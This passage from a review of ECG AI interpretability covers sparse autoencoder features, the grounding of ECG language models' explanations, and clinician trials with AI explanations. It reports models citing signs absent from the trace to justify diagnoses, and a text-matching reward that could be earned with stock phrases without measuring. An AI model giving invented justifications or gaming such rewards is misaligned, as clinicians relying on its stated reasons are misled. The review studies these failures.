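That is still far more than chance would produce among lists of 768 numbers. The average could also come from a mixture of features that return almost unchanged in every run and features that never return. As a group, the features of two dictionaries covered much the same part of the representation, with an overlap of 0.70 to 0.78, so the autoencoders find the information in roughly the same region but divide it into different features.

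Suppose a hospital's software shows a cardiologist that it reported an infarct because feature 4,213, labelled "late notch in V2", was active. The supplier then retrains the autoencoder. The transformer and the patient's predicted probability of an infarct are unchanged, but the software now lists two other features as the reason. At least one of these explanations must be incomplete, and the cardiologist cannot tell which. Another hospital with the same transformer but a different autoencoder could see different reasons from the start.

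The supplier could freeze the dictionary, which would keep the explanations consistent without making them more correct. It would be better to train several autoencoders and show clinicians only the features that appear in all of them. Duan and colleagues report no such check for CADENCE. The problem also arises outside ECG models. *Position* (2025) calls on interpretability researchers to prioritize consistent features, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that autoencoders can function alike without having the same features.

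### What the brain studies add

EEG researchers did similar work slightly before CADENCE, which Duan and colleagues describe as the first study of its kind on a physiological signal. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025) put a sparse autoencoder inside a transformer trained on recordings of nerve cells. *Mechanistic Interpretability of EEG Foundation Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lehn-Schiøler, Kjær and colleagues, May 2026) analysed three EEG transformers using recordings from 3,036 people.

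The researchers first checked that the autoencoder preserved the information each model used. When they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the AUROC for separating normal from abnormal EEGs fell by at most 0.017. They then tried to change one concept at a time, such as age, by ranking the features by how closely they matched it and setting the top-ranked ones to their averages in a comparison group. They used one probe to test whether the concept had disappeared and another to check that an unrelated concept was still present.

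Researchers could edit the representations of abnormality and age fairly selectively in the later layers of the model SleepFM. In the model REVE, a probe could easily read abnormality, but no edit could remove it without also damaging the representation of age. In the worst cases, which the researchers call "wrecking-ball" interventions, both concepts collapsed together, and choosing features by their match to the target concept worked no better than choosing them at random.

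Something similar could easily happen in an ECG model. The PR interval and QRS complex lengthen with age, so a developer who tried to remove a model's information about age might also damage its ability to detect conduction disorders. CADENCE's test on age did not check for this damage.

Cao, Li and Zhu (2026), in *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation*, found a flaw in a common way of naming features. Researchers often remove something from the input, see which features react, and name those features after what they removed. Cao and colleagues removed alpha waves, a strong rhythm at 8 to 12 cycles per second, from EEGs and compared the effect with removing an equally wide band at 30 to 34 cycles. Across 27 combinations of model, dataset and layer, the features reacted 7.33 times as much to the loss of alpha waves. But alpha waves make up far more of the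 signal, so removing them changed the input more. When Cao and colleagues weakened the larger edit until both changed the signal equally, the ratio fell to 1.42, and in 8 of the 27 combinations the features no longer reacted more to the loss of alpha waves.

Deleting the QRS complex from an ECG changes the voltages far more than deleting a P wave, so most features will probably react more strongly, whether or not they have anything to do with the QRS complex. Attribution methods that multiply by the voltage give more weight to tall waves for a similar reason. Cao and colleagues recommend matching the size of the edits and comparing several kinds before naming a feature. They also checked their alpha-sensitive features on unaltered recordings and found that on average the features were slightly less active when alpha waves were strong, so "alpha feature" would have been a poor name for them.

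*Probing Spatial and Spectral Grounding in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about predictions. One model, LaBraM, recognised added frequency bands well, but its seizure predictions did not respond selectively to the clinically important waveforms.

The way a model was trained may also limit what an autoencoder can find. Kommineni, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aperiodic and low frequency spectral bias in reconstruction based EEG foundation models*, report that models trained mainly to reconstruct EEGs favour slow activity over fast rhythms. CSFM was also trained by reconstruction, and its squared-error loss favours accuracy on large waves. If CSFM discarded a faint, fast detail, the autoencoder could not recover it. Nobody has shown that this happens, but the possibility is a reason not to treat a missing feature as evidence that the ECG lacks the corresponding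 sign.

Research on wearable signals has focused more on whether representations are useful than on what they contain. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on overnight recordings of the brain, heart, muscles and breathing. They then froze it and trained small additional networks for each task, including tasks that use pulse signals from the wrist. Good results from a frozen model, like good results from a probe, show that useful information is present but don't identify it. The model keeps a separate representation for each channel, so researchers can at least measure how much the heart signals contribute to a prediction. CSFM also accepts pulse signals, but CADENCE covered only its twelve-lead ECGs.

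### Who could use this now

A feature is useful to developers and auditors if it suggests something to check, even if it is an imperfect explanation. For example, if CADENCE's pacemaker feature contributed heavily to a prediction of death within a year, a developer would want to know whether the model had detected a failing heart or merely a device that doctors give to people with heart disease. The developer could test the model on patients without pacemakers.

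An auditor could also examine the representation as a whole. *Looking Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compared how several ECG foundation models group recordings from different public datasets. Its ECG-JEPA is a different model from the one in ECG-InterpBench. In this model, agreement between neighbouring recordings was 1.00 for the dataset they came from and 0.57 for whether they showed atrial fibrillation. For ECGFounder, the scores were 0.72 and 0.88. ECG-JEPA evidently stores a great deal about where a recording was made, which could include electrical noise from a particular ECG machine. This gives the auditor a good reason to test the model at a new hospital, although, as with any probe, it does not prove that the model's diagnoses depend on that information.

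*The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that EEG representations contain the person's identity, and that erasing it could sometimes make clinical markers easier to read.

An auditor who finds no suspicious feature in such a search cannot conclude that the model has no shortcut. An autoencoder might spread the hum over dozens of features or leave it in the few percent of variation that it fails to reproduce.

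The requirements for clinical use are much stricter. Both CADENCE and ECG-InterpBench state that their results are not for clinical decisions. A feature shown to a doctor would have to reappear when the supplier retrained the autoencoder, and changing the feature would have to alter the output of the diagnosis layer used at the doctor's hospital. Cardiologists would need to check the feature's name against many recordings, including ones where the model was wrong. The software would also have to show how much of the prediction the feature accounts for, because a doctor who sees one clear reason may assume it is the whole reason.

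For a weak ventricle, translating the model's features might benefit research first. Suppose several autoencoders found the same feature, such as a slow final part of the QRS complex in V5, and it was active mainly in patients with a low ejection fraction. Researchers could then measure that part of the QRS complex directly in patients elsewhere to find out, without the transformer, whether it was a real sign of the disease.

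## Do written explanations from ECG language models reflect the signal?

ECG language models usually name the right signs for a diagnosis, but they often cannot find those signs on the patient's trace. In a test published in March 2026, the best model worked through all the evidence for a diagnosis without a mistake in at most about 7 percent of cases. The diagnoses do depend on the ECG, so a model can give a correct diagnosis with an invented reason.

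ECG language models are transformers that, unlike a heat map, can name features of the signal in words, such as "The QRS complex is wide and the R wave in V6 has a notch." They can also explain why those features support the diagnosis, which is part of their appeal. Such explanations would be level 3 or 4 on the scale that Arends and colleagues proposed.

General-purpose models have become better at answering ECG questions. In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash in October 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed PULSE and ECG-R1, two models designed for ECGs, on all seven benchmarks, although it answered only 56 to 60 percent of questions correctly on the three multiple-choice benchmarks. But the researchers scored only the answers. The tests that examined models' reasons in detail covered models released up to early 2026, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini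 3.1 Pro, and newer models may do better.

### How a language model receives an ECG

A language model needs the ECG as tokens, the same form in which it receives words. One way to provide this is to draw the twelve leads as a picture and pass it through an image encoder. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Teach Multimodal LLMs to Comprehend Electrocardiographic Images*, did this for PULSE, partly because many clinics have only printed or scanned ECGs. The other way is to use an encoder that reads the voltages directly. In both cases, a small network called a projector converts the encoder's output into lists of numbers that the language model can process alongside words:

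$$z = \text{Proj}\big(\text{Encoder}(x)\big), \qquad P(y \mid z, q) = \prod_{n} P(y_n \mid y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}, z, q)$$

Here $x$ is the ECG, $q$ is the question and $y_n$ is the $n$th token of the answer. The model writes one token at a time, each depending on the ECG, the question and everything it has already written.

*GEM* (2025) introduced a model of the same name that takes both the signal and the image and sends them through one shared projector. In *ECG-R1* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues gave their model, also called ECG-R1, a separate projector for each input. They randomly left out the signal or the image during training so that the model would work with either alone. When they gave GEM the signal without the image, its diagnosis score fell by 28 percent, more than ECG-R1's did.

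### Where the reasons come from

Models need many ECGs with written explanations to learn to explain their readings, and cardiologists have not written enough, so developers use other language models to write them. PULSE learned from more than a million question-and-answer examples. According to *ECG-Reasoning-Benchmark* (Oh, Chung and colleagues, 2026), the language model Llama 3 70B wrote these examples without access to the ECG signals.

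A language model given only the label "left bundle branch block" can write that the QRS complex is wide and the R waves are notched. But the label does not specify whether this patient's QRS complex lasts 125 or 165 milliseconds, or which leads show the notch. A model trained on text generated this way learns what people usually write about a diagnosis.

GEM's developers improved on this with 30,000 examples that include measurements of individual heartbeats. Jin and colleagues also used measurements to produce 30,000 examples for ECG-R1:

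1. A conventional program measured each lead beat by beat, including the PR interval, the QRS duration and the ST segment.
2. Software combined the measurements with a reading procedure and thresholds from an ECG textbook.
3. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1 used them to write a six-step analysis and a diagnosis.

DeepSeek did not receive the trace, but its text at least started from the patient's own numbers. Jin and colleagues then trained ECG-R1 further with a reward for each step of its analysis:

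$$r_k = \frac{\text{reference phrases that appear in step } k \text{ of the model's text}}{\text{all reference phrases for step } k}$$

The reference phrases came from DeepSeek's analysis of the same ECG. If they were "wide QRS complex" and "normal PR interval" and ECG-R1 wrote only the first, its reward was 0.5. Because the reward compares text with text, a model could earn it either by measuring the QRS complex or by writing "wide QRS complex" whenever the ECG as a whole resembled a bundle branch block.

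Some newer models have the same weakness. *Reasoning Before Diagnosis* (2026) used one language model to play the part of a cardiologist and another to reformat its analyses. The researchers prohibited the second model from adding information, which limits new errors but does not remove errors already in the analyses. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) connects the signal to the language model in a new way, but it uses the same training text as PULSE and GEM.

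Developers often use a language model to grade the explanations too. DeepSeek, which had written ECG-R1's training examples, scored ECG-R1's explanations 80.6 for grounding in ECG features and GPT-5.1's 47.3. Jin and colleagues repeated the grading with another language model, and four cardiologists also rated ECG-R1's explanations above GPT-5.1's. Oh and colleagues object that a grader without the ECG can judge only whether an explanation is medically plausible.

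### One left bundle branch block, 19 questions

Oh and colleagues designed a test that checks each step of a model's reasoning against the signal. Their software marks the waves on an ECG, measures them and applies textbook rules for 17 diagnoses, which three specialists validated. The test has over 6,400 samples from PTB-XL and MIMIC-IV-ECG. The researchers kept only recordings on which the software agreed with the dataset's label and removed borderline cases, so the samples are clear examples of each condition. A model that fails on them would probably struggle more with ordinary patients.

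The model first answers a direct question, such as whether the ECG suggests left bundle branch block. It then has to establish the findings that support the diagnosis. In one type of left bundle branch block case there are four:

| Finding | What the model must point to |
|---|---|
| Long QRS duration | A stretch of trace with a QRS complex, and the range of its duration |
| Dominant S waves in V1 and V2 | A stretch with such a wave |
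| Upright QRS complexes without Q waves in the lateral leads (those facing the heart's left side) | The leads and a stretch of trace |
| Notched R waves in the lateral leads | The leads and a stretch of trace |

The model has to select long QRS duration from a list of possible criteria and then indicate whether it is present. Next, it picks the stretch of trace that contains a QRS complex and chooses a range for the duration, such as 140 to 150 milliseconds. Finally, it answers whether the evidence is enough to make the diagnosis. The correct answer at this point is "further findings are required", because the QRS complex is also wide in right bundle branch block. The other three findings follow the same pattern, for a total of 19 questions after the opening one.

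These are some of the results on PTB-XL:

| Model | First diagnostic question correct | Whole chain correct | Diagnosis correct when given the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-R1 | 85.9% | 6.4% | 22.6% |
| GEM | 84.4% | 4.4% | 67.3% |
| PULSE | 81.4% | 3.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 67.7% | 6.3% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7% | 6.8% | 92.0% |
| Random answers | 49.7% | 0.2% | 33.7% |

ECG-R1 had an advantage on the first question because its developers had trained it on data from both collections. But Oh and colleagues appear to have given ECG-R1 and GEM only images, although both models can also read the signal.

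### How strict is the test?

One wrong answer fails the whole chain. Someone who answered each question correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, would complete 14 percent of 19-question chains. At 11 questions, about the average for a PTB-XL case, the figure would be 31 percent. Doctors also take shortcuts and may accept a diagnosis from one unmistakable sign without checking the rest.

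Oh and colleagues therefore tried a more lenient version that forgives a model for settling on a diagnosis too early. The best score rose only to 11.3 percent. They also gave 73 of the PTB-XL cases to two physicians, who completed 56 and 71 percent of the chains, so the test is hard but far from impossible. The scores for each kind of question on those cases show where the models failed:

| Question | ECG-R1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Two physicians |
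|---|---|---|---|
| Which criterion matters? | 85.2% | 96.2% | 100%, 100% |
| Is the finding present? | 73.1% | 61.0% | 89.6%, 93.4% |
| Which leads show it? | 53.7% | 68.3% | 97.6%, 100% |
| Which stretch of trace shows it? | 25.7% | 53.3% | 100%, 99.4% |
| What range is the measurement in? | 29.9% | 36.4% | 95.3%, 100% |
| Is the diagnosis settled? | 35.7% | 67.0% | 86.8%, 92.3% |

Gemini 3 Flash scored almost as well as the physicians on the criteria, but it was only somewhat better than chance at telling whether a finding was present. ECG-R1 chose the right section of the trace about as often as random guessing among four options would. Completion fell slightly when the models had to give their own locations and measurements, so the multiple-choice format was not the main obstacle.

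When Oh and colleagues supplied all the correct findings, most general-purpose models diagnosed well. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.3 percent even without an ECG, so it was reasoning from the supplied text. ECG-R1 fell to 22.6 percent, mostly because of the question's format. It repeatedly chose "further findings are required" when no more were needed, and it scored about 90 percent when the only options were "yes" and "no".

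### The same reasoning with another patient's ECG

Oh and colleagues tested how much the models relied on the ECG by removing it or replacing it with one from a patient with a different diagnosis. ECG-R1's diagnoses clearly depend on the signal, since its accuracy on the first question fell from 85.9 percent to 50.1 percent without an ECG and to 54.2 percent with the wrong one.

The reasoning changed much less. ECG-R1 completed an average of 1.79 of the four steps per finding with the right ECG and 1.51 with no ECG. This is partly expected, since a model can name a criterion from medical knowledge alone. More troubling, Gemini 3 Flash completed 5.4 percent of the chains with the wrong patient's ECG, compared with 6.8 percent with the right one. Oh and colleagues conclude that the models take a general impression from the ECG and make little use of its details.

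A model that also receives the patient's records may be just as accurate without the ECG. In *ECG Mirage*, Liang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to predict which emergency patients would need intensive care. With a standard training method, its balanced accuracy was 74.7 percent with the patient's ECG, 73.8 percent with another patient's and 74.7 percent with none. The study didn't examine written explanations, but if this model had cited ST depression as its reason, that would have been misleading even for a patient who had it.

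### Testing observation and medical logic separately

In *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?*, Xu, Haresamudram and colleagues (2026) let models explain their answers freely, then graded the explanations in two ways using ECG_ReasonEval, their system from March 2026.

The perception test measures whether the text describes the signal correctly. A language model splits the explanation into separate claims, such as "the intervals between beats are irregular", and writes a short program to check each one against the recording. The deduction test measures whether the text fits the diagnosis. Software deletes the name of the diagnosis from the text, finds the five closest entries in a library of diagnostic criteria, and counts how many belong to the correct diagnosis.

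The results below are for a task with eight diagnoses from MIMIC-IV-ECG. OpenTSLM and QoQ-Med are medical models that read the signal, while Claude and Gemini received an image. The last row comes from separate checks on cardiologists' reports and on criteria that three physicians wrote:

| Source of the text | Claims confirmed | Texts with every claim confirmed | Deduction score | Correct diagnosis |
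|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTSLM | 52% | 7% | 0.12 | 1% |
| QoQ-Med | 47% | 3% | 0.12 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56% | 4% | 0.21 | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 15% | 0.31 | 33% |
| Physicians | 83% | 67% | 0.75–0.78 | – |

As with the 19-question chain, requiring every claim to be confirmed is a strict standard. If 63 percent of claims are true and a text makes five independent ones, all five will be true only about 10 percent of the time. Even so, more than a third of the best model's individual claims failed the check.

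Xu and colleagues report that the models that read the signal were better at perception and the general-purpose models were better at deduction. The evidence for the perception claim is weak. All claims were confirmed in 30 percent of OpenTSLM's texts about wave shapes and 25 percent of QoQ-Med's texts about rhythm, but neither model exceeded 9 percent on the other tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, scored 15 or 16 percent on every task.

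Deduction scores rose with diagnostic accuracy (correlation of 0.70), while perception scores hardly did (0.18). Some of the first correlation results from how the test is scored, because a well-reasoned case for the wrong diagnosis will match the wrong criteria. The weak second correlation is more informative, since it means that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its descriptions are true.

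The checker also makes mistakes. It fully confirmed only 67 percent of the cardiologists' reports, and it accepted 12 percent of reports in which the researchers reversed the findings, for instance by changing ST elevation to ST depression. Physicians reviewed a sample of the rejected reports and found that 63 percent of the rejections came from small measurement differences, such as a QRS duration of 121 milliseconds instead of 120. In 17 percent, the physicians agreed with the checker that the cardiologist's report was wrong.

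### How a correct diagnosis gets an invented reason

In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly diagnosed a heart attack and cited "deep QS complexes" and deep Q waves. Both are signs of a heart attack, but neither was in the recording.

The formula for generating text shows how this can happen. Once the model has written "infarction", that word influences every later token. Descriptions of infarcts often mention deep Q waves, so the model can be very likely to mention them even if nothing in $z$ represents a Q wave. Xu and colleagues suspect that Claude chose a diagnosis and then justified it, partly because its text stated the diagnosis first. This order is weak evidence by itself, since doctors often state their conclusion first too.

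A model that writes its analysis before its answer may still describe a feature it has not measured. ECG-R1 writes its analysis first, but its encoder could already provide a strong general impression of bundle branch block. That would make "wide QRS complex" a likely phrase whether or not the model had extracted the QRS duration.

Invented reasons are hard to notice because they are often true. Most ECGs with left bundle branch block show the textbook signs, so a model that lists those signs without checking the signal will usually be right. It will tend to be wrong about unusual patients, for whom doctors most need an accurate description.

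### Can automatic measurements catch inventions?

A program can detect a false statement about QRS duration by measuring the QRS complex. *RAG-TRACE* (Irankhah, Salehzehi and Hosseini, 2026) tested this kind of check on reports for 1,083 PTB-XL patients. To write the reports, GPT-4.1-mini used a separate classifier's estimates of the likely diagnoses and cards listing the criteria for those diagnoses. Of the 47 cards in the library, 14 had a numerical test, such as a QRS duration of at least 120 milliseconds. The other 33, on subjects such as potassium and troponin, had none.

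In 46.8 percent of the reports, GPT-4.1-mini applied at least one criterion that the measurements contradicted or could not test. The rate was this high partly because the researchers deliberately included untestable cards in the library. It fell to 13.8 percent when the library contained only the 14 testable cards.

A simple rule then removed every criterion that the measurements did not support. Of the 647 criteria it removed, 639 had no numerical test and eight failed one. The rule seldom discarded good evidence, since it kept 268 of the 269 criteria that a second measurement program supported. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, made many more false claims, and the rule removed 211 of them.

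The check did not correct any diagnoses. The share of GPT-4.1-mini reports with a diagnosis that the experts had not made stayed at 10.1 percent, or 23.0 percent by a broader count. A report with a wrong diagnosis might be more convincing after the check, because all its measurements would be true.

Measurements can also be correct but irrelevant. Irankhah and colleagues tried a stricter rule that required both measurement programs to agree. Of the 204 criteria that passed, cardiologists had recorded the corresponding finding for only 27.5 percent.

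Other developers build the check into the writing process. *ATRIA* (2026) describes a system in which one language model reviews another's draft and flags statements that the earlier analysis doesn't support. In one case it flagged advice about troponin tests because the system had no troponin data. In *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do* (2026), software coloured the P waves, QRS complexes and T waves on the image before a small model read it, which improved the model's measurements and diagnoses. Wang and colleagues used measurements to make better training examples. Their software alters a real ECG, for example by lengthening the PR interval, and measures it again before writing a question about it.

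These methods can make the text more accurate, but the model may still not have based its diagnosis on what the text describes. A model that relied on the ambulance machines' hum could write "ST elevation in V2 to V4", and a measurement program would confirm the statement for most of the heart attacks the model detected.

The risk is more obvious when one model makes the diagnosis and another explains it. *Enhancing Explainable Cardiac Diagnosis with Guide-Grounded Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which a convolutional network classifies the ECG and a language model writes the report from the network's Grad-CAM map and a guide based on textbooks. The language model has no other information about how the network reached its answer. Arends and colleagues found that Grad-CAM can miss what a network relied on, so a report based on its map could be fluent and medically correct but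 unrelated to the network's calculation.

Editing the ECG would better test whether the stated reason matters. If a model's explanation gives a long PR interval as the reason for diagnosing first-degree atrioventricular block, software like that of Wang and colleagues could shorten the interval and leave the rest of the trace alone. The diagnosis should then change. If the text changed but the diagnosis did not, the model probably had not relied on the PR interval.

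Even the simpler checks are of limited use when a model reports a weak ventricle, because that condition has no agreed ECG sign. *ECG-LLM* (2026) describes a language model that answers questions about ultrasound findings from the ECG alone. A program could confirm its statement that a QRS complex lasts 130 milliseconds, but neither the program nor a cardiologist could determine whether that measurement justified the answer.

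## Do explanations help clinicians make better decisions?

ECG experiments have not yet shown that explanations improve clinicians' decisions when the AI is sometimes wrong. In the most informative experiment, explanations did not significantly change accuracy, but they made readers more likely to give up a correct diagnosis for the AI's wrong one. Many studies measure only whether clinicians like explanations, which they may do even if their decisions don't improve.

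None of these experiments used explanations from a transformer, and in several, the researchers prepared the AI's answers themselves instead of using a working model. The results probably still apply to transformers.

### How trust can rise while accuracy falls

Researchers can measure whether clinicians like an explanation, whether it raises their trust in the model, whether it helps them accept right answers and reject wrong ones, and whether their final decisions improve. These outcomes don't have to move together. Suppose a doctor checks ten ECGs for signs of infarction, and a model is right about seven of them:

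| ECGs | Model's answer | Doctor, without explanations | Doctor, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Right | Agrees, right | Agrees, right |
| 7 | Right | Disagrees, wrong | Agrees, right |
| 8 and 9 | Wrong | Disagrees, right | Agrees, wrong |
| 10 | Wrong | Agrees, wrong | Agrees, wrong |

Suppose a doctor reads ten ECGs with a model's help. Without explanations, the doctor agrees with the model on seven ECGs and is right about eight. With explanations, the doctor agrees on all ten and is right about seven. The explanations would probably score well on a questionnaire about trust, even though the doctor was less accurate with them.

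The overall effect also depends on how often the model is right. If $a$ is the share of cases it gets right, explanations change a clinician's accuracy by

$$\Delta = a\,\Delta_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{right}}$ is the change in the clinician's accuracy when the model is right, and $\Delta_{\text{wrong}}$ is the change when it is wrong. Suppose explanations add 3 percentage points when the model is right and subtract 15 when it is wrong. Overall accuracy then rises by 1.2 points if the model is right 90 percent of the time, but falls by 2.4 points if it is right 70 percent of the time. An experiment in which the AI is always right measures only $\Delta_{\text{right}}$, so it can easily overstate the benefit of explanations.

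### What clinicians said about explanations

In *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification* (Riek, Gokhale et al., 2024), three clinicians reviewed heat maps for 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. The maps came from a convolutional network that detects heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. On a scale from −3 to +3, the clinicians gave the maps an average of 0.96 for clinical relevance and 0.66 for helpfulness. Their confidence in the network's predictions was higher, at 1.71.

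That confidence may have been reasonable, because the network was about as accurate as the clinicians (AUROC 0.872 versus 0.855). But the clinicians judged each ECG before rating its map, so the ratings do not show whether the maps would have changed any diagnosis. The clinicians also noticed that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues suggest this is because the network's filters combine information across leads.

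Heat maps can also lower trust. In *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis* (Storås, Andersen and colleagues, 2023), two physicians examined Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network that predicts a patient's sex from an ECG. They expected the maps to mark the same part of every QRS complex, but most did not, and neither physician could find a feature that the maps consistently highlighted. They had less confidence in the network afterwards. The 15 maps they inspected closely came from the normal ECGs that the network had classified with the highest certainty, so borderline predictions cannot explain the inconsistency.

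Storås and colleagues concluded that the maps were not useful in the clinic. But the loss of confidence may have been reasonable, because the network was right about only 74 percent of the test ECGs, while other networks trained on the same collection had exceeded 84 percent. The physicians were not heart specialists, but cardiologists might not have done much better, since doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from an ECG.

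In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists said that an AI-generated report increased their trust, and 7 said the reports gave them new clinical insights. The model they were judging was much simpler than a transformer. It classified heartbeats from 40 measured features, such as QRS duration, and a language model turned the most important features into text. The cardiologists only rated statements about the reports and made no diagnoses, so the survey measured their opinions, not their performance. The two published examples, a premature ventricular beat and a normal beat, were both classified correctly. A fluent report about a misclassified beat might have increased trust just as much.

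### An experiment with wrong advice

The best ECG evidence comes from *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023), in which 44 cardiology residents and specialists in Siena diagnosed 20 ECGs with help from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. A cardiologist wrote an explanation for each answer and deliberately made 40 percent of the explanations incorrect or partly irrelevant. The participants believed an AI had written them.

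The researchers randomly divided the readers into two groups. In the human-first group, readers diagnosed each ECG unaided, then received the AI's answer and finally its explanation, and they could change their diagnosis at each step. In the AI-first group, the AI's answer appeared with the ECG from the start, and the explanation followed once the reader had made a diagnosis. These are the shares of correct diagnoses:

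| Readers | Unaided | With the AI's answer | With answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices, human-first | 45% | 63% | 67% |
| Experts, human-first | 66% | 68% | 69% |
| Novices, AI-first | – | 83% | 82% |
| Experts, AI-first | – | 82% | 82% |

The explanations never changed accuracy by more than four points, and their overall effect was not statistically significant. The timing of the AI's answer made a much larger difference. Readers who saw it before making their own diagnosis were more accurate than those who saw it afterward, which surprised the researchers, who had thought an early answer might bias readers. However, the AI-first group never diagnosed the ECGs unaided, so there is no baseline to compare, and its members may have been better readers to begin with.

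Cabitza and colleagues also examined what readers did when they disagreed with the AI. In the human-first group, explanations made readers significantly less likely to keep a correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong. They also made readers more likely to abandon a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right. The explanations moved readers towards the AI's diagnosis in both situations, and the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

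One reason may be that readers could not tell good explanations from bad ones. They rated how understandable, appropriate and useful each explanation was. In *Painting the black box white*, Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022) found no significant difference between the ratings for correct and faulty explanations. Readers who rated the explanations higher changed their diagnoses more often (correlation of 0.57) and trusted AI more at the end (0.71).

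Trust in AI rose significantly among novices but not among experts. Every reader received both the AI's answers and its explanations, so the rise may have come partly from the answers, which were more accurate than the average unaided reader's. A novice who was right 45 percent of the time had reason to trust an AI that was right 70 percent of the time.

Readers saw the explanations only after making a diagnosis with the AI's answer, and the explanations might have had more influence if shown alongside that answer. A cardiologist wrote the explanations as text, so the results are probably most relevant to ECG language models, which also give fluent reasons that may be false.

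### Marks on the trace

Marks on an ECG can direct a doctor's eyes without improving the diagnosis. Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me or Show Me*, tracked the eye movements of physicians in Würzburg as they read nine ECGs. Three of the ECGs came without support, three had the relevant segments marked in colour, and three came with a written diagnosis. The researchers prepared all the support, and it was always correct:

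| Measure | ECG only | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Viewing time spent on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Sense of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

Only the gain from the written diagnosis was statistically significant. Physicians spent much more time on the relevant segments when these were marked, but this time did not correlate with accuracy. A coloured box can draw attention to ST elevation, but the physician still has to know that it is a sign of infarction.

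Of the 23 physicians, 14 preferred the written diagnosis. Many found the marks distracting and hard to ignore, and some felt that the marks biased them or interrupted their usual way of reading an ECG. But physicians did not always accept the written diagnosis, although it was always right. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that physicians may have rejected it when they could not find the evidence on the trace. If so, marks and a diagnosis together might work better.

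*AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a study summary by the company OwnYourAI, describes a later experiment that tested that combination with 58 physicians. Without support, physicians interpreted 57 percent of the ECGs correctly. When the AI's diagnosis appeared immediately, accuracy was 75 percent without marks and 76 percent with them. When physicians studied the ECG alone before seeing the diagnosis, accuracy was 70 percent without marks and 78 percent with them. With immediate support, the marks increased the average time from 86 to 101 seconds.

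The eight-point gain is the most encouraging ECG result for explanations, though the summary does not include its statistical significance. The AI was again always right, so a physician who copied every answer would have scored 100 percent. These experiments can therefore test only whether marks help clinicians accept good advice, not whether they help them reject bad advice.

It is also unclear when the AI's answer should appear. In Siena, readers did much better when it came first, but with marks, the 58 physicians did slightly better when they first looked unaided. The University of Würzburg's *Clinician-AI Protocols*, an outline for a follow-up study, describes the findings on timing and presentation as partly contradictory.

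### The pull of a highlighted ST segment

Suppose a patient has chest pain and raised ST segments in most leads. The doctor notices that the PR segment, the flat stretch just before the QRS complex, is lower than normal. This suggests inflammation of the sac around the heart rather than an infarct. A model then reports an infarct and highlights the ST segments in V2 to V4. If the doctor abandons the correct diagnosis because of the report, that is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own better evidence.

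A second doctor suspects an infarct from the start. The highlighted ST segments fit that diagnosis, so the doctor stops looking before noticing the PR segments. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing belief and neglect evidence against it.

In both cases, the highlight may contribute very little evidence. How much it should change a doctor's belief that the model is right depends on how often the same highlight appears when the model is wrong:

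$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{highlight} \mid \text{model right})}{P(\text{highlight} \mid \text{model wrong})}$$

If the map marks the ST segments in 90 percent of correct infarct reports and 85 percent of false ones, this marking is only 1.06 times as likely when the report is correct. A doctor who thought the model had a 50 percent chance of being right should then raise that estimate to about 51 percent. A doctor who treats the marking as strong support will overestimate the model's reliability. The guideline comparison by Gumpfer and colleagues covered only correct positive predictions, so it can't show how often the map marks the same segments in false reports.

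Automation bias can be severe without any explanation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish the AI's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong:

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
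|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

An explanation would have to overcome this pull to be useful, and the Siena results suggest that it can add to it instead.

Doctors also accept wrong ECG readings in practice, even though many say they distrust the machines. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a false automatic diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, which led to unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10 percent.

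*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that physicians changed about 30 percent of 159,630 automatic readings. Those with less than 15 years of experience changed 24.7 percent, compared with 41.5 percent for those with 16 to 23 years. The less experienced physicians may have been more susceptible to automation bias, but this can't be determined from the rates alone, because the readings they left unchanged may have been correct.

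### Evidence from other diagnoses

Explanations have helped in some experiments on medical images and done harm in others. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, found both positive and negative effects among 53 studies that prominently featured explanations or displays of uncertainty.

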